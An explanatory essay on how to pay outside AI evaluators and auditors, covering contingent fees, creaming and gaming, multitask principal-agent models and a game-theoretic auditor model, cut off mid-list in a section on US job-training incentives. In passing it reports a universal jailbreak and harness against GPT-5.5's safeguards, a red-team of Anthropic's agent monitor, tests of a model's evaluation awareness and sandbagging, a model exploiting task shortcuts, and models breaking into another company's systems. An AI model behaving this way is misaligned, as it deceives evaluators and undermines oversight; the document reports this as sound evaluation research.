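# Paying outside AI evaluators and auditors for results: incentives, gaming and contract design

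## External AI evaluation and the ways to pay for it

External AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or the review of a developer's safety practices, by an organisation outside the company that built the system. These evaluators may be non-profit laboratories, commercial firms or government institutes. Developers use them to check their own safety claims before a release. Governments use them because few agencies can test advanced systems unaided, and insurers need their evidence to price policies against AI failures. Laws are also starting to require external evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other measures, an Illinois statute that requires large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028.

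All of these buyers must decide what the evaluator's fee will depend on. Under a flat fee, the evaluator earns the same whether it searches thoroughly or not. A bonus for each flaw found, or for finding none, changes what the evaluator looks for and may change what it reports. Buyers therefore have to work out which results they can pay for without making the evidence less reliable.

### What evaluators do

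The word "evaluation" covers several jobs, which differ in what the buyer has in hand at the end.

One purpose of an outside evaluation is to measure what a system can do at its best. METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (counted in the time a person would need) that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The resulting number depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats an avoidably weak harness as a failure of measurement, because the score then understates what the model can do.

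Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. In AI evaluation, the usual target is a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that drew prohibited cyber-attack content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the pattern at each turn of a longer task. Red-teaming produces a set of failures that the developer can try to reproduce and fix.

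An audit examines the company as well as the model. The auditor uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. An early step in this direction came in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It applied red-team methods to Anthropic's internal oversight rather than to a product on sale.

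### How much outside evaluation exists

Developers still do most testing themselves. A 2026 mapping, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so amount to a little over two per card, and the same outside organisations recur across developers. Some of these evaluators take money from developers whose models they help to assess. Overall, most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

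The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true amount of outside work is probably larger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testers without naming them. The field is still small. The paper estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Evaluators typically get a few days to a few weeks for an assessment, under a confidential contract that the two sides negotiate afresh each time.

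Developers commission only some of this work. Governments can also build tests themselves, hire contractors or give grants to third parties, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers these three routes alongside development by AI companies. Whoever commissions a test, the evaluator needs access to the model and the computing power to run it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) find in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the companies under evaluation, or institutions in a few well-resourced countries, largely control both. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers its outside assessors direct payment, credits towards the use of its models, or both, and that some decline. An assessor that declines payment may still depend on the developer for access and computing power.

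### What a fee can depend on

The simplest way to pay evaluators is for their time, or with a fixed fee for an agreed piece of work. The buyer only has to check the hours worked or that the report has arrived. A fixed fee requires a forecast of how much work is needed, which can be wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that when the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, their visit to OpenAI's offices took six days instead of the planned two.

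Milestone payments spread the fee over stages of the work. The buyer must be able to observe that each stage is complete and that the evaluator kept to its plan. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying when data collection ends, when the evaluator delivers a package of evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final assessment.

Hourly fees, fixed fees and milestone payments all pay for work done or time spent. An outcome payment is a fee that depends on a measured result, and it can take several forms.

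Payment per finding is already common in computer security through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who report valid flaws. The buyer must be able to reproduce a flaw, recognise a duplicate and judge a flaw's severity. OpenAI runs a bounty for safety flaws in its AI products. For attacks in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent, it requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time.

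The fee can also be a share of the money recovered, as it is for some auditors of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The buyer then needs to know how much money was recovered and how much of it is left after any appeals. Few flaws in an AI system involve money that can be recovered in this way.

Paying an evaluator for a favourable verdict is the easiest arrangement for the buyer, who only has to observe the verdict. It also yields the least information, because the evaluator earns more by passing the system regardless of its condition.

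Bounties, recovery shares and fees for a favourable verdict are all contingent fees, because the amount depends on what the evaluator finds or concludes. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to earn more for a good result or for finding more failures. Evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for their own work, which cover contingent compensation, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI states that none of its payments to outside assessors depends on the results. Its bounty does pay per flaw, but this is only a partial exception, because someone who reports a flaw for a bounty does not vouch for the rest of the system.

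Under accuracy pay, the fee depends on how well a report matches an independent check, whatever the report concludes. The buyer must therefore be able to find out the truth about at least a sample of the cases. It can order a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the evaluator's work unannounced, or it can use planted faults, which are flaws deliberately put into a system to measure how many the evaluator detects.

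The last option is to tie the fee to the system's safety in later use. The buyer must then track incidents over months or years and work out which ones a competent evaluator could have foreseen.

### Why results are hard to pay for

Nearly every buyer cares about whether a system proves safe after the evaluation, but severe harms are too rare to be a good basis for a fee. If a system has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a severe incident in a given year, and a careful evaluation followed by repairs would halve that chance, a contract might offer the evaluator a $1 million bonus for a year without such an incident. An evaluator that does nothing would have a 99.5% chance of collecting the bonus, and one that does the job well would have a 99.75% chance. The careful work raises expected pay by only $2,500, which would not buy many days of an expert's time. These figures are invented, but the problem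 does not depend on their exact size. Whenever the harm is unlikely to begin with, an evaluator that does nothing will collect the bonus almost as often as a careful one.

Paying based on the report itself avoids the wait, but a clean report can mean either a safe system or a weak search. Suppose half of all systems of some type contain a serious flaw, and evaluators never raise false alarms. If a thorough search detects an existing flaw 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. If a cursory search detects it 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 44%, though the two reports may read exactly alike.

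Test results suggest that an evaluator's findings depend heavily on how hard it searches. When the UK institute tested models' ability to attack simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance under one harness and budget, not the limit of the model's ability. An evaluator that used less computing would therefore save money and, without any dishonesty, report a more reassuring score. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety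 reasoning.

An AI system may recognise that it is being inspected, a problem that factory inspectors do not face. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning traces, the written record of its intermediate steps, showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being evaluated in 52% of the samples. A good result under those conditions is still evidence, but weaker evidence than the score alone would suggest.

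The buyer often knows less than the evaluator. A ministry or an insurer pays for outside expertise because it lacks its own, so it can hardly judge whether the expert tried the right attacks. A developer knows its system far better than any outsider but may still be unable to tell how hard the outsider looked. According to Brundage and colleagues, many evaluations depend on private prompts, specialised skill or particular technical settings that nobody fully documents, and public reports often omit details that another party would need to verify the result. If the buyer cannot observe effort or judge quality, it ends up basing the fee on something it can count.

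### Creaming, parking and gaming

Governments have long paid contractors by results to run job programmes, and research on these programmes has named the behaviours that often follow. One is creaming, which means choosing the easy cases because they earn the payment at least cost. An AI evaluator paid by the number of attack types it tests could run well-known jailbreaks from public collections in an afternoon and leave out an attack that needs a virologist for three weeks.

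Such tests vary widely in cost. Automated evaluations are at the cheap end. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes them as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the marker. The exercise that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 is at the expensive end. A panel of specialists devised their own biological scenarios from start to finish, worked through them with a version of the model that refuses nothing, and judged how much it would help a novice. A buyer who pays a fee per test pays the same for both kinds unless the contract distinguishes between them.

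*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluations of general capability are widespread, while those of bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices remain uneven. This pattern resembles creaming, but developers' own priorities could produce it as easily as payment terms could.

Parking means accepting hard cases but doing little for them. Suppose a fixed-fee contract names five areas of risk, including whether an AI agent would sabotage a research project over several weeks. The evaluator asks the model a dozen short questions and records the area as covered. This can be harder to detect than creaming, where a skipped test leaves a gap in the report.

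Gaming means raising the measured result without raising the result the buyer wants. If a red team is paid per finding, it could reword one jailbreak thirty times and submit thirty reports, although the developer has learned of only one weakness. Scores can also be gamed, because they depend on decisions about what to count. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A developer would prefer the higher figure when advertising its model's abilities and the lower one when arguing that the model poses little danger. If METR's fee had depended on the score, it would have had a financial interest in which successes to exclude.

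## Two models of how payment distorts an evaluator's work

Creaming and gaming often need no dishonesty, because an evaluator that spends its time on whatever pays most will do some of both. Economists study such choices with principal-agent models, in which a principal (here the buyer of an evaluation) pays an agent (the evaluator) whose effort the principal cannot see. One of these models describes an agent that divides its time between work the buyer can measure and work the buyer cannot measure. Another, built for AI auditing, adds a company that sees how good its auditor is before deciding how safely to behave.

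### A bonus for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard account of pay for work with several tasks. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder at the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test does not measure. Single-task models could not capture this problem because they represented only how hard the agent worked.

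The contract in their model is linear, meaning the fee equals a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times measured performance. The fixed sum determines how the two sides split the gains, and the bonus rate determines what the agent does. Measured performance depends partly on luck, so a bonus makes the agent's income uncertain, and a risk-averse agent will want compensation for that. This risk is the main reason to keep the bonus rate low when the agent has only one task. Having several tasks adds another reason, which applies even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

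Suppose a red team would willingly spend ten days on a contract without any bonus, because its members like the work. Beyond ten days, they find each extra day more burdensome than the last. The buyer wants three days on known jailbreaks and seven on an open-ended search for new ones. The team likes both kinds of work equally, so under a flat fee it has no reason to object. Then the buyer adds a bonus for each known jailbreak tested. Only testing now earns extra, so the team spends all ten days on it. If the bonus is large enough, the team also works an eleventh and a twelfth day on testing. The buyer would then have gained nine days of testing, which it can count, and lost all seven days of search.

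In this example even a tiny bonus makes the evaluator stop searching, because a day of one task substitutes perfectly for a day of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of the result for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and a job done without any is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to spend no time on detail. A penalty for punctuality would make the builder neglect the schedule and work fewer hours. With neither, the builder works the hours it is willing to work anyway and divides them as the owner wishes. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed fee.

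The result depends on how much effort people give without a bonus. That effort doesn't affect the best contract in a single-task model, but in this model it is the work the client gets for a flat fee. If the red team did nothing unless a bonus made it worthwhile, a flat fee would produce no testing and no search. The case for flat fees is therefore stronger for a non-profit whose staff want to find dangerous flaws than for a firm that would deliver the shortest report its contract allows.

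Real tasks compete less completely than in the builder's case. A red team that has set up its tools for known attacks, for example, may find some of the later search easier. The general formula allows for this. Suppose a unit of testing is worth 1 to the buyer and a unit of search is worth 3. The buyer can measure only testing, the team does some search unprompted, and risk plays no part. If each extra unit of testing displaces c units of search, the best bonus rate is 1 − 3c. The rate is 1, the full value of the testing, when testing displaces no search. When each unit of testing displaces a third of a unit of search, the buyer loses as much as it gains and the best bonus is zero. If testing displaces more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would be useless in practice if the team could freely lower its measured score. These rates would be the same even if the buyer measured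 testing perfectly.

If testing makes search easier, c is negative and the best bonus rises above 1. A buyer would therefore want to know how the two kinds of work interact before setting a rate. An evaluator may know this from experience, but the answer affects its pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should group tasks into jobs by how easily it can measure them, because the distortion comes from mixing measurable and unmeasurable tasks in the same job. One worker gets the measurable tasks and strong incentives, and another gets the rest with weak ones. A buyer of AI evaluations could apply this by paying one firm per completed run of a standard test set and paying a separate team a flat fee for open-ended search. This works only if the per-run payment cannot draw staff and computing power away from the second team, which would be hard to prevent within a single small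 organisation.

Some evidence from ordinary business supports the theory, but none of it concerns evaluators. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. They also observe that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality closely. Both patterns fit the model, but they could have other explanations.

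### The angle between what is measured and what is valued

The measure in the builder's case does not respond to the neglected task at all, but most measures respond a little. For example, a count of successful attacks rises somewhat when a red team discovers a new kind of attack, though by far less than the discovery is worth. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts based on something other than the principal's objective do not in general produce the best possible effort, even from an agent that is indifferent to risk. The size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

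In a later article (2002), Baker expressed that relation as an angle. On a graph with testing on one axis and search on the other, one arrow shows the mix of effort that the buyer values, and another shows the mix that raises the measured score. A bonus on the score produces the right mix if the arrows point the same way, and effort of no use to the buyer if they are at right angles. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) uses the same angle to measure distortion.

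Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a version with two tasks that can be solved by hand. Applied to an evaluator with invented figures, it runs as follows:

- value to the buyer = 1 × testing + 3 × search
- measured score = 1 × testing + 0.2 × search
- cost to the evaluator = ½ × testing² + ½ × search²

Because effort is squared in the cost, each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before. If the buyer could dictate effort directly, it would ask for 1 unit of testing and 3 of search, the levels at which the cost of one more unit equals its value. The work would be worth 1 + 9 = 10 and would cost 5, leaving a surplus of 5 for the two sides to share.

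But the buyer can pay only on the score. At a bonus rate b, an extra unit of testing earns the evaluator b and an extra unit of search earns it 0.2b. The evaluator therefore supplies b units of testing and 0.2b units of search. This work is worth b + 0.6b = 1.6b to the buyer and costs the evaluator ½b² + ½(0.2b)² = 0.52b². The surplus, 1.6b − 0.52b², is largest when b = 1.6/1.04, or about 1.54.

At that rate, the evaluator does 1.54 units of testing, about 1.5 times the ideal amount, and 0.31 units of search, about a tenth of the ideal. The surplus is 1.23, about 25% of the possible 5. In this version of the model, the best bonus always yields a share of the attainable surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Here the angle is about 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.496, which gives a share of 0.246.

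No rate can raise the surplus above 25% of the maximum, because the rate changes how much work the evaluator does but not how that work is divided between testing and search. A higher rate produces a little more search and much more unwanted testing, and above a rate of about 3.1 the work costs more than it is worth. Doubling the points awarded for everything would only halve the best rate. A buyer in this position gains more by improving the measure than by adjusting the rate. If the score responded equally to testing and search, the best rate would be 2, the evaluator would do 2 units of each, and the surplus would reach 4, or 80% of the maximum.

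Paying for results works even less well when the evaluator dislikes risk. Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula for the final period of a contract adds a term equal to the agent's dislike of risk multiplied by the uncertainty in its results. If that term equals 1 in the example, the best rate falls from 1.54 to 0.78 and the surplus halves, to about 13% of the maximum. Many specialist evaluators are small organisations that an unlucky quarter could seriously harm, so they may need a large premium to accept a fee that depends on their findings.

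Gibbons, following Baker, warns against choosing a measure because it has tracked real value in the past. The useful test is whether paying on the measure leads people to do valuable things. A measure and real value can move together because the same outside events affect both. For example, the number of flaws that a red team reports will probably track the value of its work across many contracts, because badly built systems have more flaws to find and more need of an evaluation. A buyer can learn little from that correlation about how a team would behave if it earned a fee for each flaw.

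Gibbons describes how the American retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need. Sears abolished the commission in 1992. The mechanics, like AI evaluators, were experts reporting faults to people who could not check the diagnosis. Gibbons also cites a firm whose output rose after it moved its windscreen installers from salaries to piece rates. Installing a windscreen is a narrow job that an employer can easily check. Running a fixed set of automated tests on a model may be almost as narrow and easy to check, but searching for unknown dangers is not.

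### What the multitask model leaves out

In Gibbons's version, a strong bonus is best even though the measure is poor, while in the builder's case any bonus does harm. The results differ because, as Gibbons points out, his cost formula rules out tasks that compete for the agent's attention, so more testing never makes search harder. His agent also does nothing without a bonus, so even a bonus tied to a poor measure is better than none. A buyer choosing between the two contracts has to judge how far testing would crowd out search and how much search the evaluator would do anyway, both of which are hard to observe from outside.

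The buyer also has to know what the work is worth. The example assumes search is worth three times as much as testing, but nobody could confidently write such a number into a real contract, because the value of looking for unknown flaws depends on which flaws exist.

The linear contract is another simplification. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend it with an earlier proof that it is optimal when an agent adjusts its effort continuously and sees its results as they accumulate. Many real contracts instead pay a lump sum for reaching a target. Gibbons notes that such targets change behaviour over the course of a contract, because an agent gains nothing from further effort once it reaches the target. A red team that received its whole bonus for twenty confirmed jailbreaks would have little reason to look for another, even a serious one.

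A flat fee does not remove every distortion either. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus if good scores make them look talented and lead to a higher salary later. An evaluator on a flat fee also has a reputation to build, and a spectacular jailbreak will probably attract more clients than a careful account of routine failures. In their model, a distorted bonus can help by shifting effort in the opposite direction. If reputation already draws a red team towards spectacular attacks, a modest payment for routine coverage might improve the balance.

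A buyer can also reduce the distortion by choosing the right evaluator. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), by the finance economist Pierre Chaigneau and a co-author, argues that when firms can measure some results better than others, they should hire managers who care more than the firm does about the poorly measured ones. The firm can then pay strong bonuses on the well-measured results, since the managers will keep working on the others because they care about them. For an AI developer, this would mean choosing a red team already inclined towards open-ended search and paying it a bonus for routine coverage. But a buyer who cannot measure search may also find it hard to tell which teams care about it.

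### Auditors whose quality companies can see

In the multitask model, the evaluator's actions do not change the system being tested. But a company that expects a thorough audit may become more careful, which is usually the purpose of auditing it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines how this affects auditors' pay. In its model, a government funds private auditors to check AI companies but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. This closely resembles the arrangement Hadfield and Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets*, where governments would require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

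The auditor moves first and decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A good auditor detects 60% of violations but makes a net loss of 1 before any government payment. A poor auditor detects nothing and breaks even. The units are arbitrary, so all other amounts are measured relative to the loss of 1. The company then sees which kind of auditor it has and decides whether to take safety precautions.

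Bova and colleagues model companies racing to bring a new AI capability to market, where skipping precautions makes them faster. In the paper's main example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster. Two unsafe companies can therefore expect only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 times what two safe ones would earn. But a safe company with an unsafe rival tends to lose the race, so both skip precautions. The paper uses "dilemma zone" for the conditions in which society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to skip precautions. A good auditor can change the outcome by catching unsafe companies and slowing them to half the speed of a safe one.

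A company can be safe always, never, or only when it faces a good auditor (conditional safety). The government wants good auditors because they make conditionally safe companies behave safely, so it needs a payment that rewards good auditors but not poor ones. A flat payment fails because both good and poor auditors receive it, and poor auditors have lower costs.

The paper compares two alternatives. Under "adversarial" pay, which a 2023 preprint of the paper called a bounty, the government pays an auditor for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant" pay, the government pays every auditor but takes the payment back if it discovers that the auditor missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, the auditors' net payoffs are as follows.

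| How companies behave | Adversarial pay: good auditor | Adversarial pay: poor auditor | Vigilant pay: good auditor | Vigilant pay: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When companies are conditionally safe, a good auditor under adversarial pay prompts them to take precautions, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A poor auditor also catches nobody, because it cannot detect violations, but it breaks even. Auditors therefore do better by doing poor work, and the companies go on skipping precautions. Under vigilant pay, the good auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and has 0.2 left after costs. The poor auditor lets violations through and loses the payment when the government discovers them, which leaves it with 0 and makes good auditing the more profitable choice.

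### Why a larger bounty does not help

The table might suggest that the bounty was simply too small, since it does not cover a good auditor's costs even when every company is unsafe. Raising it to 2 fixes that: an auditor that detects 60% of violations would then earn 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Auditors would begin to invest. Companies would see this and become safe, and the bounties would stop. Each good auditor would again be losing 1, so auditors would cut their investment and the violations would return. Successful deterrence leaves nothing to catch, and a payment that depends on catching something disappears just when the auditor has done its job. (Bova and colleagues conclude that no increase in spending on adversarial pay would reduce the risk.)

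Adversarial pay becomes perverse if poor auditors can detect some violations. If they catch half, conditionally safe companies still break the rules under a poor auditor, who therefore collects 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average, while a good auditor still loses 1. The government would be paying auditors for being weak enough that companies choose to break the rules.

Whether auditors deter misconduct is an empirical question, and some evidence comes from the recovery auditors that Medicare pays by results. Bova and colleagues instead simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies, which occasionally try a new strategy and tend to copy others that are doing better. They calculate how much time the two groups spend in each combination of strategies over the long run. Under adversarial pay in the dilemma zone, auditors learn not to invest and companies remain unsafe.

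Vigilant pay does better, weakening the cycle of investment and neglect, but it does not end the cycle, and some auditors remain poor even in the dilemma zone. As the table shows, a conditionally safe company and an always safe one behave identically when all auditors are good, so nothing stops companies from drifting towards unconditional safety. Once they do, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, because there are no violations to miss. Auditors then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

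The paper also tests a mixture of the two schemes. The benefits of vigilant pay mostly disappear when adversarial pay makes up 20% of the incentive, but largely remain at 10%. Most of this difference comes from the size of the vigilant payment, so it is weak evidence that bounties themselves do harm. If the total stays at 1.2, a 20% adversarial share leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which doesn't cover the good auditor's loss of 1. A 10% share leaves 1.08, which does. A government with a larger budget could presumably add a small bounty and still keep good auditors in business.

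### How large the payment must be

Under the vigilant scheme, good auditing pays better than poor auditing only if a good auditor's profit plus the payment, g, exceeds what a poor auditor can expect. The good auditor gets −1 + g, since conditionally safe companies leave it no violations to miss. The poor auditor gets 0 plus the part of g it keeps, which the paper sets at g × p², where p is its probability of detecting each violation. The square fits the model's races between pairs of companies, where an auditor facing two violators must catch both to keep its payment.

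The condition is therefore −1 + g > g × p², or g > 1/(1 − p²). The numerator, 1 in this example, is the difference in profit between poor and good auditors. If poor auditors detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed that difference, so 1.2 is enough. If they detect half of violations, the threshold rises to 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A payment of 1.2 would then fail, because the good auditor would earn 0.2 and the poor one 0.3.

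The second calculation assumes that companies still behave safely under good auditors and unsafely under poor ones. That would be doubtful if good auditors caught 60% of violations and poor ones 50%, since few companies would change their plans over so small a difference. It is more plausible if good auditors catch 90%. Bova and colleagues likewise find that as poor auditors improve, vigilant pay costs the government more and reduces risk less.

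The threshold also depends on costs that nobody has measured for AI auditing. The paper assumes that good audits are less profitable than poor ones because they require scarce staff and expensive tools. If companies would pay more for a respected auditor, the difference in profit could shrink or vanish, and the government would have little reason to subsidise quality. If the difference exceeded the government's payment, vigilant pay would fail.

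### If companies cannot see the auditor's quality

These results all assume that companies learn how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave. This is partly realistic for AI evaluation. Developers negotiate the access, time and scope of each assessment, so they can often guess how thorough it will be. But evaluators often arrive after a model has been trained, when the developer is less able to adjust its behaviour. The developer could still use what it learned when preparing its next model.

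*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models the auditing of "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained AI model. It assumes that neither the operator nor the auditor sees what the other has chosen. This assumption is based on unannounced inspections by data-protection authorities in the EU and France.

Vigilant pay loses much of its advantage when companies do not know how good their auditor is, because the auditor's quality then cannot influence their behaviour. Suppose an auditor checks one company, and a share q of companies are unsafe. Under adversarial pay, the auditor earns a bounty g for a catch. Becoming good raises the chance of a bounty from zero to 0.6q, which is worth 0.6 × g × q. Under vigilant pay, the auditor loses a payment g for a miss. Becoming good lowers the chance of that loss from q to 0.4q, which is also worth 0.6 × g × q.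 The auditor therefore has the same incentive to invest in becoming good under both schemes.

With a payment of 1.2, that reason is never strong enough, since it is worth at most 0.72 and good auditing costs 1. With a payment of 10, investing is worthwhile as long as more than a sixth of companies are unsafe. When violations fall below that level, auditors stop investing and companies relapse, until violations rise above it and auditors invest again, which makes companies more careful. Either scheme would therefore tend to hold violations at around one in six, but a good auditor would collect about 1 per audit from bounties and about 9.3 from vigilant payments. The bounty is the cheaper scheme where companies cannot see how good their auditor is, provided that auditors report honestly.

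Raising the fines on unsafe companies would not lower the one-in-six figure, which depends only on the auditor's pay and costs. With larger fines, fewer good auditors are needed to deter companies, so fewer auditors invest. This is a standard result for inspection games, in which an inspector and the party it inspects each try to outguess the other. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which cites Bova and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to the oversight of AI systems. Larger penalties lead to fewer audits, while how well a system behaves depends on what the auditor stands to gain.

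### Misses that nobody discovers, and false alarms

Vigilant pay also assumes that the government finds out whenever an auditor has missed a violation. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the government to understand the newest AI systems and monitor companies independently. That is a lot to require, since governments turn to private auditors partly because they lack such expertise.

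Suppose the government discovers a poor auditor's failure only with probability d. A poor auditor that detects nothing then keeps its payment with probability 1 − d, and the threshold becomes g > 1/d. The payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half of all failures, and 10 if it discovers a tenth. With the paper's payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of failures. If it learned of failures only through severe incidents, and 1 in 200 failures led to one, the payment would have to be more than 200 times the extra cost of a good audit. Vigilant pay is therefore of little use for rare catastrophes unless the buyer can uncover misses another way, such as with planted faults or back-checks.

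Another option is to fine auditors more than they were paid. In the paper's appendix, Bova and colleagues find that a large enough penalty for negligent auditors eliminates poor auditing at all but the lowest levels of risk. With a payment of 1.2 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the total loss for a discovered miss would have to exceed 10 to deter poor auditing. But even a good auditor misses 40% of violations, so when checking a company certain to be unsafe it would expect to lose 0.4 from discovered misses, twice its profit of 0.2. Bova and colleagues warn that good auditors might leave the market if they ran a high risk of large fines.

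The model leaves out false alarms, which favours vigilant pay. Bova and colleagues object to adversarial pay partly because auditors could invent or exaggerate violations to earn the bounty. Yet an auditor under vigilant pay loses money only for violations it fails to report, so it could protect itself by reporting every company as unsafe without investigating any of them. Real auditors who did this would soon annoy their clients, but an evaluator might still list every conceivable concern so that nobody could later accuse it of missing one. Accuracy pay would avoid this problem by penalising false alarms as well as misses, but the buyer would then also have to check a sample of the alarms.

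### The cost of too much auditing

Bova and colleagues treat excessive caution as harmful. If the risk of disaster is low and precautions slow development considerably, society in their model is better off when companies take the risk. Auditors who punish companies under those conditions cause what the researchers call "overregulation". Paying auditors more makes this more likely because it keeps good auditors in business even where they are not needed. For the same reason, the best detection rate in their main example is about 60% rather than 100%.

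Vigilant pay has an unusual advantage when the gains from speed are so large that auditing cannot deter companies. Auditors then lose their payments, stop investing and leave the companies alone. A government regulator that always inspected at the same standard would prevent more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it would also slow companies when society would rather they went ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors when the government does not know how dangerous the technology is.

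This preference depends on a narrow definition of what society wants, because the basic model counts only the AI companies' payoffs and leaves out harm to everyone else. In the paper's example, the risk of disaster is around 50%, skipping precautions makes a company about four times as fast, and auditing mostly brings overregulation. Few people outside the industry would accept a 50% risk of disaster in exchange for faster development. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of having the technology early, auditing becomes much more valuable. If the harm to outsiders is large enough, they no longer consider overregulation an important concern. Larger payments, higher detection rates and penalties for negligent auditors then become easier to justify.

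When the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, the companies behave more erratically and fewer auditors invest in quality in the dilemma zone, where it is most needed. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so the result for 10 companies is probably the more relevant one. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference, but auditors in the model do not compete for clients.

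In practice, auditors do compete, and the companies under audit often choose among them. The model assigns each company an auditor and rules out collusion between the two. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to licensed private verifiers because developers would choose them, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would have their own money at stake. In the table, vigilant pay leaves a good auditor facing conditionally safe companies only 0.2 ahead of a poor one. This suggests that a developer that preferred a lenient auditor could cancel the government's incentive by offering slightly more than that.

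## US job training: agencies that timed their results

In the multitask and auditing models, an evaluator chooses how hard to work and on what, but not which results count towards its score. Real contracts often leave some of that choice to the organisation being paid. For years, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) left some of it to local agencies. It governed the main US training programme for disadvantaged people from 1982 until the Workforce Investment Act replaced it at the end of the 1990s. More than 600 agencies ran the programme, each with a monopoly in its area. They had wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them, and they received extra money if enough of their trainees found work at good wages.

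The US Labor Department also commissioned the National JTPA Study, a randomised experiment at 16 of the agencies. Economists could therefore compare the agencies' scores with how much the training helped their trainees.

### How agencies earned an award

According to *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011), states in the late 1980s set aside about 7% of their training funds for the incentive system. The average award equalled 7% of an agency's budget, and the largest equalled 57%. Agencies had to spend at least 70% of an award on training, and few administrators used the rest for staff bonuses. Administrators still wanted awards because a bigger budget paid for more training and local politicians cited the awards as proof of success.

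The most important measure was the employment rate on exit, which was the percentage of people leaving the programme between July and the following June who had a job on the day they left. People still enrolled did not count. A trainee who arrived with a job and left with the same one counted as a success.

Each agency had to beat a standard that allowed for local conditions. The Labor Department started from a level that about three-quarters of agencies had exceeded in the previous two years, which was 62.4% for adults in 1987. It then adjusted this figure for several local factors, including these two:

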